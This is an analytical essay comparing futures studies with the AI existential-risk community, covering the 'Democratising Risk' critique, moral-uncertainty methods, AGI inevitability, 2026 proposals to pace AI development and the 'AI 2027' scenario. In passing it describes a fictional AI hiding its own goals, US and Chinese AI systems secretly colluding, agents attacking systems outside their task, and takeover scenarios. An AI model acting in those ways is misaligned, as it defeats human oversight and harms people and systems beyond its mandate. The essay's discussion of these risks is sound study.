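MacAskill and the founders of futures studies all wanted to keep many futures open, but somebody still has to choose among them. Both communities can call themselves pluralist because the word can mean considering many outcomes, considering many values, or hearing from many participants, and these don't always go together. Five economists from one university can write twenty scenarios and all hope for the same one. A philosopher can weigh ten moral theories without consulting anyone. A council can invite 200 residents to discuss a single plan.

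| | Futures studies | AI existential risk community |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Several scenarios as a matter of method, though work for clients seldom reaches human extinction | Many kinds of catastrophe, but until recently few pictures of a good future |
| Values | Participants say what they hope for, usually with no rule for settling conflicts | Formal methods for weighing moral theories, used by people who mostly favour one family of theories |
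| Participants | A long-standing ideal, which the field's own organisations were slow to live up to | Mostly specialists, with little part for the public |

### A world federation and its critics

Futurists promised early on to include the whole world. The organisers of the 1972 Bucharest conference wanted a "balanced and suitable representation" of researchers from all countries, and held a session on how different peoples imagine their future. But Andersson finds that the federation founded there saw the world "primarily through the eyes of European and American intellectuals". At first, thinking about the world mostly meant overcoming the division between the Cold War blocs, but only 13 of the federation's 152 European members in 1980 came from behind the Iron Curtain.

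Eleonora Barbieri Masini, an Italian sociologist, feminist and peace activist, worked to widen the federation, first as secretary-general and then as president from 1980 to 1990. She shifted its focus towards development and peace, and UNESCO provided travel vouchers so that people from poorer countries could attend. The federation met in Cairo in 1978 to discuss communications, in Mexico City in 1981 to compare visions of desirable societies, and in Beijing in 1988 to discuss development. Futurists also began to write more about women, minorities and non-Western cultures in those years. But the Israeli–Palestinian conflict limited this widening by cutting off contact between Arab thinkers and North American and Jewish futurists, which disappointed Mahdi Elmandjra, a Moroccan official at UNESCO who helped to organise the Cairo meeting.

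Holding a conference in Cairo brings in different participants, but they may still discuss the same people's ideas. Ziauddin Sardar, a British writer born in Pakistan, made this complaint in "Colonizing the Future", published in *Futures* in 1993. He argued that the West was occupying the future as it had once occupied territory, and that futures studies was helping. In his view, forecasts presented Western technology as everyone's destiny, and the field studied other cultures but seldom drew its concepts from them. Jungk and Galtung had made similar criticisms of governments and corporations in 1969, but Sardar was criticizing their own field. The founding books that futurists usually list, by the Western writers Polak, Gabor, Kahn and de Jouvenel, support his point about whose ideas counted.

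Sardar gained a good deal of influence in the field, becoming editor of *Futures* in 1999 and staying for more than a decade. Some younger futurists have since changed the methods as well as who is invited. Pupul Bisht, an Indian designer, based a foresight method on Kaavad, a tradition from Rajasthan in which a storyteller unfolds the painted panels of a wooden shrine. Participants can then begin with a familiar kind of story instead of a two-by-two table. They still rarely choose the question, because a ministry that pays for a foresight exercise usually decides its topic and what to do with the results.

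### The charges in "Democratising Risk"

The risk community's nearest equivalent to Sardar's article also came from insiders. Carla Zoe Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Luke Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) criticise the "techno-utopian approach", their term for a combination of transhumanism, a strong form of longtermism and total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the total amount of well-being in the universe. They think existential risk deserves serious study but consider this approach "too morally unrepresentative, methodologically flawed, and risky" to rely on.

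Their case starts with the definition of existential risk. Bostrom's later work treats any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. A billion years of fair, sustainable life without major new technology therefore belongs in the same category as a nuclear war that kills everyone. Ord's definition is less specific, since it refers only to the destruction of humanity's "long-term potential". He hopes people will work out what that potential is in a "Long Reflection", a patient discussion held once the worst dangers are over. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can tell what threatens our potential without some idea of what it is. People with very different values would like to avoid extinction, and Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study that risk separately from the question of which societies are good.

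Cremer announced the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (Cremer, 2021), where one commenter doubted that the definition makes much practical difference. Someone might want eight billion unmodified humans to go on living on Earth for 100,000 years, and count each future person at 1% of a present one. If people live for 80 years, that future contains about 10 trillion people. At 1% each, they count for as much as 100 billion present people, more than twelve times the number alive today. This person and a transhumanist would both pay a great deal to stop an asteroid. But the transhumanist might call a permanent ban on superintelligent AI a catastrophe, while the other might welcome it. Cremer and Kemp's objection is therefore strongest where AI strategy is most contested.

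Cremer and Kemp also argue that the field's members do not represent the humanity they want to protect. They cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of whom were men. Effective altruism is less lopsided, but still mostly male and white. In the 2022 survey by Rethink Priorities, which regularly polls the movement, about two thirds of the roughly 3,500 respondents were men and about three quarters were white. In the 2019 survey, about 80% favoured consequentialism, the family of moral theories that judge actions by their results, compared with the 23.6% that Cremer and Kemp report from a survey of philosophers. The effective altruism surveys cover everyone in the movement who chose to answer, including people who work on poverty or animal welfare, so they are only a rough guide to AI risk researchers.

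Cremer and Kemp concede that an unpopular view may be correct, but they argue that relying on one unusual view is dangerous when nobody knows which view is right, especially as its supporters gain influence. By 2021, existential risk had appeared in a report by the UN secretary-general, and Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, had cited Ord.

The complaints about method do not depend on anyone's values. Existential risk researchers often take one hazard at a time and ask whether it could kill everyone. Disaster researchers also ask how exposed and vulnerable people are, and what damage the response might do. For example, suppose people were cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, and a war or a solar flare stopped the spraying for long enough. Temperatures would rise very fast, and people would have to cope with both disasters at once. A researcher who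 looked only at the spraying might not see a global threat. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that a few colleagues had already proposed broader frameworks, but say hardly anyone used them. In May 2021, one such paper from 2018 had 24 citations, while Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2013 had 1,046 between them. Bostrom's papers had more time to collect citations, but probably not enough to explain a gap that large.

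Finally, Cremer and Kemp fear that governments will misuse the field's ideas. Leaders often gain special powers in an emergency and keep them afterwards. The threat of nuclear war helped to justify giving the American president sole power to launch nuclear weapons, and a threat of extinction could justify even greater powers. Their main example is Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which considers what to do if some future invention lets a few people destroy civilisation. One of his answers is for everyone to wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, which officials would monitor using AI.

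Cremer and Kemp ask why the field doesn't pay more attention to banning dangerous technologies. The question was fairer in 2021 than it is now, because Yudkowsky's institute now wants to stop AI development. A forum commenter also pointed out that rival countries would be unlikely to give up a technology with military uses unless an international body had the power to enforce a ban, and Cremer and Kemp distrust strong global governance.

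*Democratising Risk* calls for deliberative assemblies and a wider pool of ordinary citizens to approve the existential risk field's policy recommendations, since those citizens will bear the risk. Kemp, a coauthor, later made a similar proposal for research on extreme climate change in *Reply to Bhowmik et al* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues). Futurists had already spent years developing this kind of participation, and Jungk had been running workshops for concerned citizens decades earlier. But *Democratising Risk* recommends learning from climate science and disaster research and doesn't mention futures studies, so even these critics apparently didn't think of looking there.

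### How the community answered

Cremer's post is mostly about what happened before publication. The paper went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, and she writes that she and Kemp lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. Some senior scholars tried to prevent its publication, largely because they feared it would offend funders. She says she doesn't know whether that fear was justified, and adds that many effective altruists engaged with the arguments carefully and improved them.

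Funders replied quickly in the comments. MacAskill said he was sorry about what the pair had been through and offered to help pay for more in-depth criticism. People from Open Philanthropy and EA Funds, another source of grants, also welcomed criticism. These replies are evidence of the funders' intentions, but researchers can censor themselves even if no funder would punish them. One commenter posted anonymously, believing that open disagreement would probably end any hope of a job or grant in effective altruism.

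On the substance, one of the most popular replies said that the paper covered too much and skipped obvious counterarguments, such as the case for "differential technological development" (speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones) and the difficulty of including future generations in a democratic process. Cremer answered that the paper was meant to list open questions, rather like a research agenda. This is only a partial defence, because the paper also concluded that the approach it criticised was too flawed to rely on.

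Other commenters thought Cremer and Kemp had misread Bostrom, who presents the vulnerable world as a hypothesis and says that despots could use mass surveillance to protect their rule. Cremer replied that the issue was how readers take the idea, and that Bostrom had published it in a policy journal with a box of policy implications. Another commenter sensibly suggested that authors should either label such work as philosophy that nobody should apply directly, or discuss the dangers as thoroughly as policy advice requires.

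Readers later learned that Émile Torres had worked on an early draft, and some felt that Cremer and Kemp should have disclosed it. Cremer explained that she and Kemp had parted from Torres because they wanted different content and a different tone. She had also expected effective altruists to discount arguments that came with Torres's name. She had some reason to, since a few people in the discussion argued, with Torres in mind, that the community should ignore or expose critics who act in bad faith.

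Cremer's post also asked for structural changes, such as breaking up the big funders, protecting whistle-blowers and giving ordinary members some control over grants. A sympathetic commenter asked how anyone would break up a private foundation. A later forum article, *How democratic is effective altruism really*, quotes Cremer as saying that the community had held an essay competition for critics and written 253 comments on the paper, but had changed none of the things that "could have made a difference". Sardar's colleagues in futures studies, by contrast, had let him edit their journal. Within the existential risk community, the researchers around the Cambridge centre were more receptive than the funders' side, and SJ Beard and Tom Hobson included Cremer and Kemp's paper in *An Anthology of Global Risk* in 2024.

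### A parliament of theories

The risk community takes disagreement seriously by including it in its reasoning. A researcher unsure which moral theory is right can give each one a probability, as she would with rival scientific theories, and then look for an action that makes sense given all of them.

Suppose she gives 60% weight to a theory that puts future generations first and 40% to one that puts personal liberty first. She has to decide whether to spend a budget on disaster shelters instead of legal aid, and whether to support worldwide surveillance to catch people making biological weapons. Compared with doing neither, the two proposals score as follows under each theory.

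| Proposal | Future generations first | Liberty first |
|---|---|---|
| Build the shelters | +10 | −2 |
| Start the surveillance | +3 | −10 |

The simplest method is to multiply each score by the probability of its theory and add up the results. The shelters get 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 5.2, so she builds them. Surveillance gets 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 10 = −2.2, so she rejects it.

This works only if both theories measure value on the same scale. If the first theory counts all the people who might ever live, its scores might be 10 trillion and 3 trillion. Surveillance then wins easily, and would still win if she gave that theory only a one-in-a-million chance of being right. Cremer and Kemp object that such methods tend to favour total utilitarianism once researchers assume a large future population.

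Bostrom and Ord's moral parliament avoids this. The researcher imagines 100 delegates, 60 for future generations and 40 for liberty. Under ordinary majority voting, the 60 would win every time, so Bostrom suggested that delegates bargain as if each side's chance of winning a vote equalled its share of the seats. Without a deal, each proposal has a 60% chance of passing. The future-generations side expects 0.6 × 13 = 7.8 points, and the liberty side expects 0.6 × −12 = −7.2. If they agree to build the shelters and drop the surveillance, they get 10 and −2, which is better for both. Multiplying the future-generations side's scores by a trillion doesn't change this, because that side still prefers 10 trillion to 7.8 trillion.

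Ord describes a version with real people, which he calls moral trade. Someone who cares most about poverty agrees to give up meat if someone who cares most about animals gives money to a charity for the poor. Each thinks the exchange has made the world better, although neither has changed the other's mind. Supporters of two rival parties could likewise agree to give £100 each to a hospital instead of to their campaigns, leaving the parties as evenly matched as before.

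### Delegates and the people they stand for

The moral parliament can make one person's reasoning fairer, but she still decides which theories get seats, and a theory she has never heard of gets none. If most of her colleagues are consequentialists, their parliaments will probably have consequentialist majorities too, so consulting them won't help much.

She also has to speak for the delegates. In the example, she decided that surveillance takes 10 points from the liberty side. A real campaigner for civil liberties might tell her that no deal could make it acceptable, or that similar programmes have failed to catch terrorists. Imaginary delegates can't supply facts that she doesn't know. People who lose a real vote also have some reason to accept the result that they wouldn't have in somebody else's thought experiment, because they had a chance to persuade the others.

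Moral trade does better here because real people can refuse an offer, but they need something to trade. A Bangladeshi farmer who objects to what a Californian laboratory is building has very little to offer it.

An imaginary parliament has an advantage over a real one in that it can include people who don't exist yet. The critics of *Democratising Risk* were right that democracy's inability to include them is a serious problem. A real assembly could assign some members to speak for people born in 2150, but it would then be relying on stand-ins too. A model of other people's values is useful for checking a decision before making it and may be the only option for the unborn, but it is a poor substitute for asking people who are alive.

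Just after the paper appeared, the pseudonymous forum user freedomandutility (2021) wrote in *Technocracy vs populism* that they thought effective altruists had drifted into favouring decisions by experts without examining the question. The user said effective altruists' work on moral uncertainty was mostly about how experts should form their own opinions, and had neglected public decision-making as another way to handle that uncertainty.

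Another user, Taymon, explained in a reply why many effective altruists distrust that idea. In a Reuters poll, nearly 70% of Americans wanted "aggressive" action on climate change, but only one in three was willing to pay another $100 a year in tax for it. On Cremer's forum post, another commenter added that majorities had once held abhorrent views about women, animals and people of other races. Both points count against simply adding up opinions, but they count less against the assemblies that Cremer and Kemp propose, where members hear evidence and have to face the trade-offs of what they want before they vote.

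### Whether more people give better answers

Cremer and Kemp also argue that wider participation makes answers more accurate. They rely on work by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed with a theorem and computer simulations that a varied group of problem-solvers can beat a group of the best individuals. The philosopher Hélène Landemore built on this to argue that inclusive democracies should make better decisions than a wise few. However, Hong and Page's result requires that the problem-solvers be reasonably capable and that they vary in how they search for solutions, which may or may not match differences in age, sex or nationality. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem could not support the broad conclusions people drew from it.

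A simpler result by Page shows when variety helps with estimates. A group's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus the spread (variance) of their guesses. Suppose a safety system will fail on 10 days next year. Two engineers guess 14 and 16, and two outsiders guess 2 and 20. Each outsider is further off than either engineer, but the outsiders' average is 11 and the engineers' is 15. The outsiders' average is closer because their errors mostly cancel out. If both outsiders had guessed too high, at 20 and 30, their average would have been 25, much worse than the engineers'. Diversity and individual accuracy count equally in this equation, although Cremer and Kemp write that gains from diversity "trump" gains from individual accuracy.

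Forecasts of AI progress in the 2022 tournament resembled the second case. Both groups underestimated progress, but the superforecasters, who were the outsiders, did so by more than the AI experts. Averaging the two groups' answers would therefore have given a worse forecast than the experts' alone, instead of correcting the experts' mistake.

A commenter on Cremer's post asked whether she would also want a citizens' assembly to replace the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose scientists are not typical of humanity. She replied that the paper had never proposed replacing experts. Another commenter explained that citizens' assemblies on climate usually begin by hearing from scientists. For AI, engineers could likewise estimate how often a safety system will fail, and citizens could decide how much risk to accept in return for the benefits.

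That division of labour is sensible, but technical experts sometimes need facts that other people have. Suppose the engineers assume that hospital staff will respond whenever an AI system raises an alarm. The nurses may know that everyone on the night shift switches the alarm off because it sounds too often. They can't judge the system's code, but the engineers need this information to get their estimate right.

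## What futures scholars say AI strategists miss

Critics of AI strategy object to its assumptions as well as to who takes part. They say strategists treat AGI as inevitable, publish forecasts that could help start a race, and pay more attention to dangerous machines than to the societies that would have to cope with them. Few of these critics are professional futurists. Most work in political science, disaster research or AI itself, although their arguments are close to those of Jungk and Inayatullah.

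### Whether AGI is inevitable

Fisher and Severini, two political scientists at Georgetown University, make the most detailed case about inevitability in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025). They divide the debate into transformationalists, who expect AI to change society profoundly, and sceptics, who don't. Strong transformationalists are certain of the change, while weak ones only think it likely. Weak sceptics accept long-range forecasting but expect progress to level off. Strong sceptics think nobody can usefully forecast technology that far ahead.

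Strong transformationalists get their basic argument from the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1993 that technology keeps accelerating, that clever machines will build cleverer ones, and that nobody will let a rival build them first. Fisher and Severini find the same ideas in Ray Kurzweil and in Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom avoided Kurzweil's curves and relied on surveys of experts instead. But about two thirds of those experts came from conferences that the pollsters had organised, so many may already have believed in AGI.

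Fisher and Severini argue that the disagreement rests on three questions that no experiment can settle. Can something non-biological be intelligent, and could we tell? How far ahead can anyone predict technology? Will new ideas keep outpacing the obstacles to progress? On the last question, they cite a 2020 study that found research productivity was halving about every 13 years.

Both camps have made bad predictions. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and expected technological progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Theodore Modis, a sceptic who publishes in the futures journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, fitted a curve that levels off to internet use in 2005 and expected use to settle at around 72%. Use in the United States is now about 92%.

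Critics of the transformationalists expect them to prove too much. Kurzweil's forecast depends on exponential growth continuing indefinitely, but a government planning for 2030 only has to assume that current trends will last a few more years. It doesn't need a theory of intelligence either, since AI that did most AI research would have much the same effects whether or not philosophers agreed that it could think. Fisher and Severini also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's argument that systems trained on human behaviour won't outperform humans. That argument looks weak now that METR finds models usually matching or beating skilled people on its coding tasks.

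Their best argument concerns Vinge's point about rivals. If AGI becomes inevitable, they write, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was. A simple game shows how this could happen. Suppose two companies each score 10 if both slow down and 4 if both race. A company that races alone scores 8, and one that slows down alone scores 0. If a company thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, it can expect 10*p* from slowing down and 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*) from racing, so slowing down is better whenever *p* is above two thirds. If each company thinks the other is bound to race, both will race, and the outcome will seem to confirm their belief.

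But this depends on the scores. If racing alone is worth 12, each company does better by racing whatever it expects the other to do. Persuading people that AGI isn't inevitable would then change nothing, and the companies would need an agreement with inspections and penalties.

### Slowing down in 2026

In 2026 many people in the AI industry began to ask for such an agreement. By September, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from July. They wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. They treated Vinge's race as a problem to solve, although one signatory, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, still wrote of "the coming intelligence explosion".

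Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had also changed his mind about slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He writes that AI has been speeding up its own development since the summer of 2026, and that he was also alarmed when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task.

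*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice", because the risk depends on what people choose to do. He agrees on this point with Cooke, who two years earlier had criticised effective altruists for picturing catastrophes as "cosmic dice-rolls".

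They disagree about whether to pause AI development. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. "Undesirable" is a value judgement, but "infeasible" is a forecast about what governments and rival companies will do. By making that forecast, the head of a leading company gives his rivals a reason to keep going. He also mentions that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which suggests that some cooperation is possible.

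Many people in the AI existential risk community want to go further than Amodei. Katja Grace (2026) argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than the risk of regulating too much. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6–12 months and wants a pause. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares the situation to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and complains that Amodei would slow the car from 90 to 85 km/h when he should stop it.

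### What two or three days leaves out

Häggström was reacting to Anthropic's first voluntary steps. The company delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making AI more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

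The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate what these measures would achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives its results. Dewi Gould and J Bostock used the same group's model to calculate the delay to superintelligence. Their title gives the main finding: Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. ("ASI" means artificial superintelligence.)

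| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all office work | 3.5–5 months |
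| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |

The six-week delay achieves so little because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the true figure is only slightly higher than 2–3 days. The figures for waiting periods are medians or single results from a model with wide uncertainty. Lifland also generously assumes that the 60–90-day rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

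The 2–3 day figure measures only when dangerous capabilities will arrive and leaves out how well prepared anyone will be. If six weeks of security work cut the chance that someone steals the model from 10% to 8%, the work would be worthwhile even if it didn't delay those capabilities at all. The figure also leaves out how other companies react. They might copy Anthropic, as Amodei hopes, or use the time to overtake it. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic is moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. Lifland himself sees some value in the 14-day wait as practice for longer ones.

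A company can claim benefits like these for almost any gesture, though, so the estimate is still a useful check. Without it, readers might assume that a six-week delay in training delays the danger by six weeks. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not gain that much time.

The charge that AI strategists treat AGI as inevitable was fairer in 2024, when Cooke wrote that effective altruists had only just begun to see it as something people could slow or stop. The charge no longer applies to much of the community, but a smaller gap remains because Lifland and Grace discuss when and how to build superintelligence, and neither argues for never building it. Lifland wants to prevent dangerous AI only until people know how to build it safely, and Grace reassures her readers that a stop probably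 wouldn't last forever. A futurist would want the scenarios to include never building superintelligence, even if few people chose that option.

### The story in *AI 2027*

The worry that forecasts can bring about what they describe has centred on *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI the year before and was already known for his 2021 scenario "What 2026 Looks Like". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes the earlier scenario as a garbled but basically reasonable history of the four years that followed.

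In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses coding agents to speed up its research. China steals one of its models, and American officials back OpenBrain more strongly for fear of losing the lead. By late 2027 AI is doing nearly all the research, and the newest system, Agent-4, hides goals of its own. When staff find evidence of this, a committee votes on whether to slow down. In one ending the company carries on, and AI eventually kills everyone. In the other the company slows down and people keep control, but a very small group holds most of the power.

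The AI Futures Project built this story from wargames and from separate forecasts of when AI would automate coding and how fast it would improve after that. It estimated that people working without AI help would need about a hundred years to reach superintelligence, and that AI could do the same work in about one. The software engineer Steve Newman objected that a single bottleneck would ruin this calculation. If 5% of the work couldn't go any faster, that part alone would take five years. In *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, the project endorsed a reply from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argued that systems better than the best people at every task would leave no slow human work, so computing power would be the only serious bottleneck.

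Another critic found that one of the timeline models relied so heavily on accelerating growth that it would predict AGI within a few years even from "a sloth with an abacus". The team admitted building that part in a "quick-and-dirty way", but said a different model had influenced its views more.

A single storyline also tends to leave out shocks. Suppose a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have a 30% chance. None is likely enough to belong in the most probable story, but if they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The team accepts this and gives it as one reason its median date for advanced AI was later than the story's, though readers who remember only the story will remember the earlier date.

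### How the predictions have done

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario, and finds most of the other predictions on track.

| Subject | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the coding test SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
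| Leading company's yearly rate of revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading AI company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading American company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The overall score depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 measurable predictions concerned computing power, so the team averaged by category to stop that subject from dominating. Averaging the predictions individually gives 75%. The team also found an error in a graph it had published. Measured progress in time horizons was 66% as fast as the graph showed, but 104% as fast as the underlying model implied.

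At 65% of the speed in *AI 2027*, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* had reported in January that Kokotajlo now expected the danger later, and quoted the psychologist Gary Marcus calling the scenario a "work of fiction". By November, however, progress was ahead of the scenario on one measure. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, cites Greenblatt's calculation that AI was already speeding up AI research by as much as the scenario had projected for about March 2027.

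None of this can show whether the scenario influenced events, because a forecast that caused the events it predicted would score as well as one that was right without influencing them.

### Whether it helped to start a race

Saffron Huang, who researches AI's effects on society at Anthropic, thinks *AI 2027* made the future look like something that happens to people. In the podcast Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, she complains that the scenario didn't show readers where they could change the outcome. A friend of hers who works on AI safety found it discouraging. Max Harms, a sympathetic reader, wrote in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* that the ending in which people survive depended on "wildly optimistic miracles" and that only the race ending was realistic.

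Kokotajlo and his coauthors had anticipated this criticism, and wrote in a footnote that they were not trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and hoped their scenario would not come true. According to Huang, Kokotajlo told her he didn't expect to have much influence, and that policy advice would make more sense once people understood where events were heading by default. He also preferred a public debate to letting a few powerful people decide in private. These answers don't fit together well, because a scenario that can start a useful public debate can also frighten officials into racing. Huang thought he underrated his influence and should have published the policy advice with the scenario.

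Within weeks, almost a million people had visited the scenario's website, and the team had given talks at Harvard and OpenAI. In May 2025, US Vice President JD Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the paper by Kokotajlo, an earlier guest of Douthat's. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, given the arms race with China, Vance said he didn't know.

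This anecdote doesn't show that Vance changed a decision, and nobody seems to have traced a budget, an export rule or a company's plans back to *AI 2027*. The race was under way before the scenario was published in April 2025, and Vinge had given the reasons for it three decades earlier. To test the charge, researchers would have to ask officials and executives about their plans before and after they read such a scenario, ideally with a comparison group who read something else.

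The project's effect on people who want to slow AI development is easier to see. The estimates for Anthropic's delay came from its model, and its staff responded to the employees' letter by spending a week on ideas for domestic rules. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to copy and less to steal. The project has influenced this debate in the opposite direction from the one critics feared.

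In July 2026 the AI Futures Project also published the positive plan it had promised, in *AI 2040*. *AI 2040* calls this second scenario, Plan A, "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the project wants the two countries to agree on a slowdown that each can verify. Plan A is close to backcasting, but it came 15 months after the warning, so Huang's complaint about timing still applies.

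Other groups have published sets of scenarios instead of a single story. CFG, a European think tank, gives each of its AI scenarios two endings, and in one scenario progress runs into technical limits. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) compares several futures on measures such as security, cooperation and job losses. These sets make it harder to mistake one path for the only one. Both sides still lack evidence about how any of these documents affect their readers.

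### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

The complaint that AI strategists study the technology and neglect its surroundings comes mainly from disaster research. Cooke explained the idea to effective altruists in the 2024 essay edited by the forecaster Nuño Sempere. Disaster researchers like to say that there is no such thing as a natural disaster, because the harm depends on more than the natural event. An earthquake is a hazard, meaning something that can do harm. Exposure means that people or buildings are in its path, and vulnerability is whatever makes them likely to suffer when it strikes, such as badly built houses. The outcome also depends on people's capacity to cope and on their response, which can make the harm worse.

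Amodei's September essay describes a possible AI failure that fits this scheme. He fears that within 6–12 months a swarm of badly aligned agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If that happened, the effects on hospitals would be one case to consider.

| Part of the risk | In this example | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Agents that break into computers on their own initiative | Better alignment, testing, slower development |
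| Exposure | Hospital systems connected to the internet | Keep some equipment offline |
| Vulnerability | Old software, and one supplier for most hospitals | Update software, use several suppliers |
| Capacity | Staff who can work from paper records | Regular practice without computers |
| Response | Officials shut down networks to stop the agents | Plan first, so that ambulances keep their communications |

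Suppose the agents reach 300 hospitals. If 80% of them can't work without their computers, 240 have to close, compared with 60 if only 20% can't. The hazard is the same in both cases, but the damage is four times as great in the first.

Disaster researchers then ask why the hospitals became so fragile. Under the "pressure and release" model that Cooke describes, deep causes such as economic systems create more specific pressures, which produce unsafe conditions. Competition for funding might push hospital managers to cut staff, and the remaining staff might stop practising with paper. Amodei's five principles wouldn't address that, because they all concern the companies and their models.

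His waiting period resembles a recommendation from safety research. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents, which he called "normal accidents", are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and react to each other too quickly for anyone to step in. One of his remedies was to add buffers and delays. A gap between finishing a model and using it to build the next one is such a buffer. But Perrow thought people should abandon systems that are both very complex and very tightly connected, which is closer to Häggström's advice than to Amodei's.

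AI strategists do study some social conditions, but they pay much more attention to the institutions around AI companies than to hospitals and power stations. For example, in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) considers a popular plan under which companies must convince auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. He expects pressure to keep going and the lack of agreed standards to turn the audits into a formality.

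### When everyone is exposed

Existential risk researchers can reasonably reply that although paper records help against a clumsy swarm of agents, every hospital, army and country might be about equally helpless against a system far more capable than any person or government. If vulnerability no longer varies, it can't be reduced from 80% to 20%, and the only useful work is on the hazard.

Cooke partly accepts this for a hostile superintelligence and asks how the world came to be exposed to it. Nobody was exposed until someone built the system, so people must have had earlier chances to intervene. This is a good question, but answering it means studying laboratories and their incentives, to which AI strategists already devote most of their work.

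Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, questions whether everyone would be helpless. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he points out that the scenario gives the attacking AI enormous powers and its victims very little. By the time AI can design plagues, he argues, people should also have much better ways to detect and resist them. His objection is convincing if the defenders have AI systems they can trust, but it fails in the scenario's race ending, where the American and Chinese systems have secretly joined forces.

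The reply from existential risk researchers also applies only once a system is unstoppable. Before then, it may need money, computers and people who will follow its instructions, and secure data centres and careful banks could make these harder to get. Weaker systems can also cause disasters short of extinction, and preparation would help with those. Vulnerability therefore matters a great deal for the failures Amodei expects within a year, but perhaps very little if superintelligence has already escaped control.

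### Losing influence slowly

Karin Kuhlemann complains that researchers prefer "sexy" risks, which may explain why they neglect social conditions. In Cooke's summary of her argument, sexy risks, such as a hostile AI takeover, belong to a recognisable discipline. "Unsexy" risks cross many disciplines, build up gradually and come mostly from ordinary behaviour. People get used to each small loss, so what counts as normal keeps changing. Kuhlemann's main example is overpopulation, which few of her colleagues accept, but the pattern doesn't depend on it.

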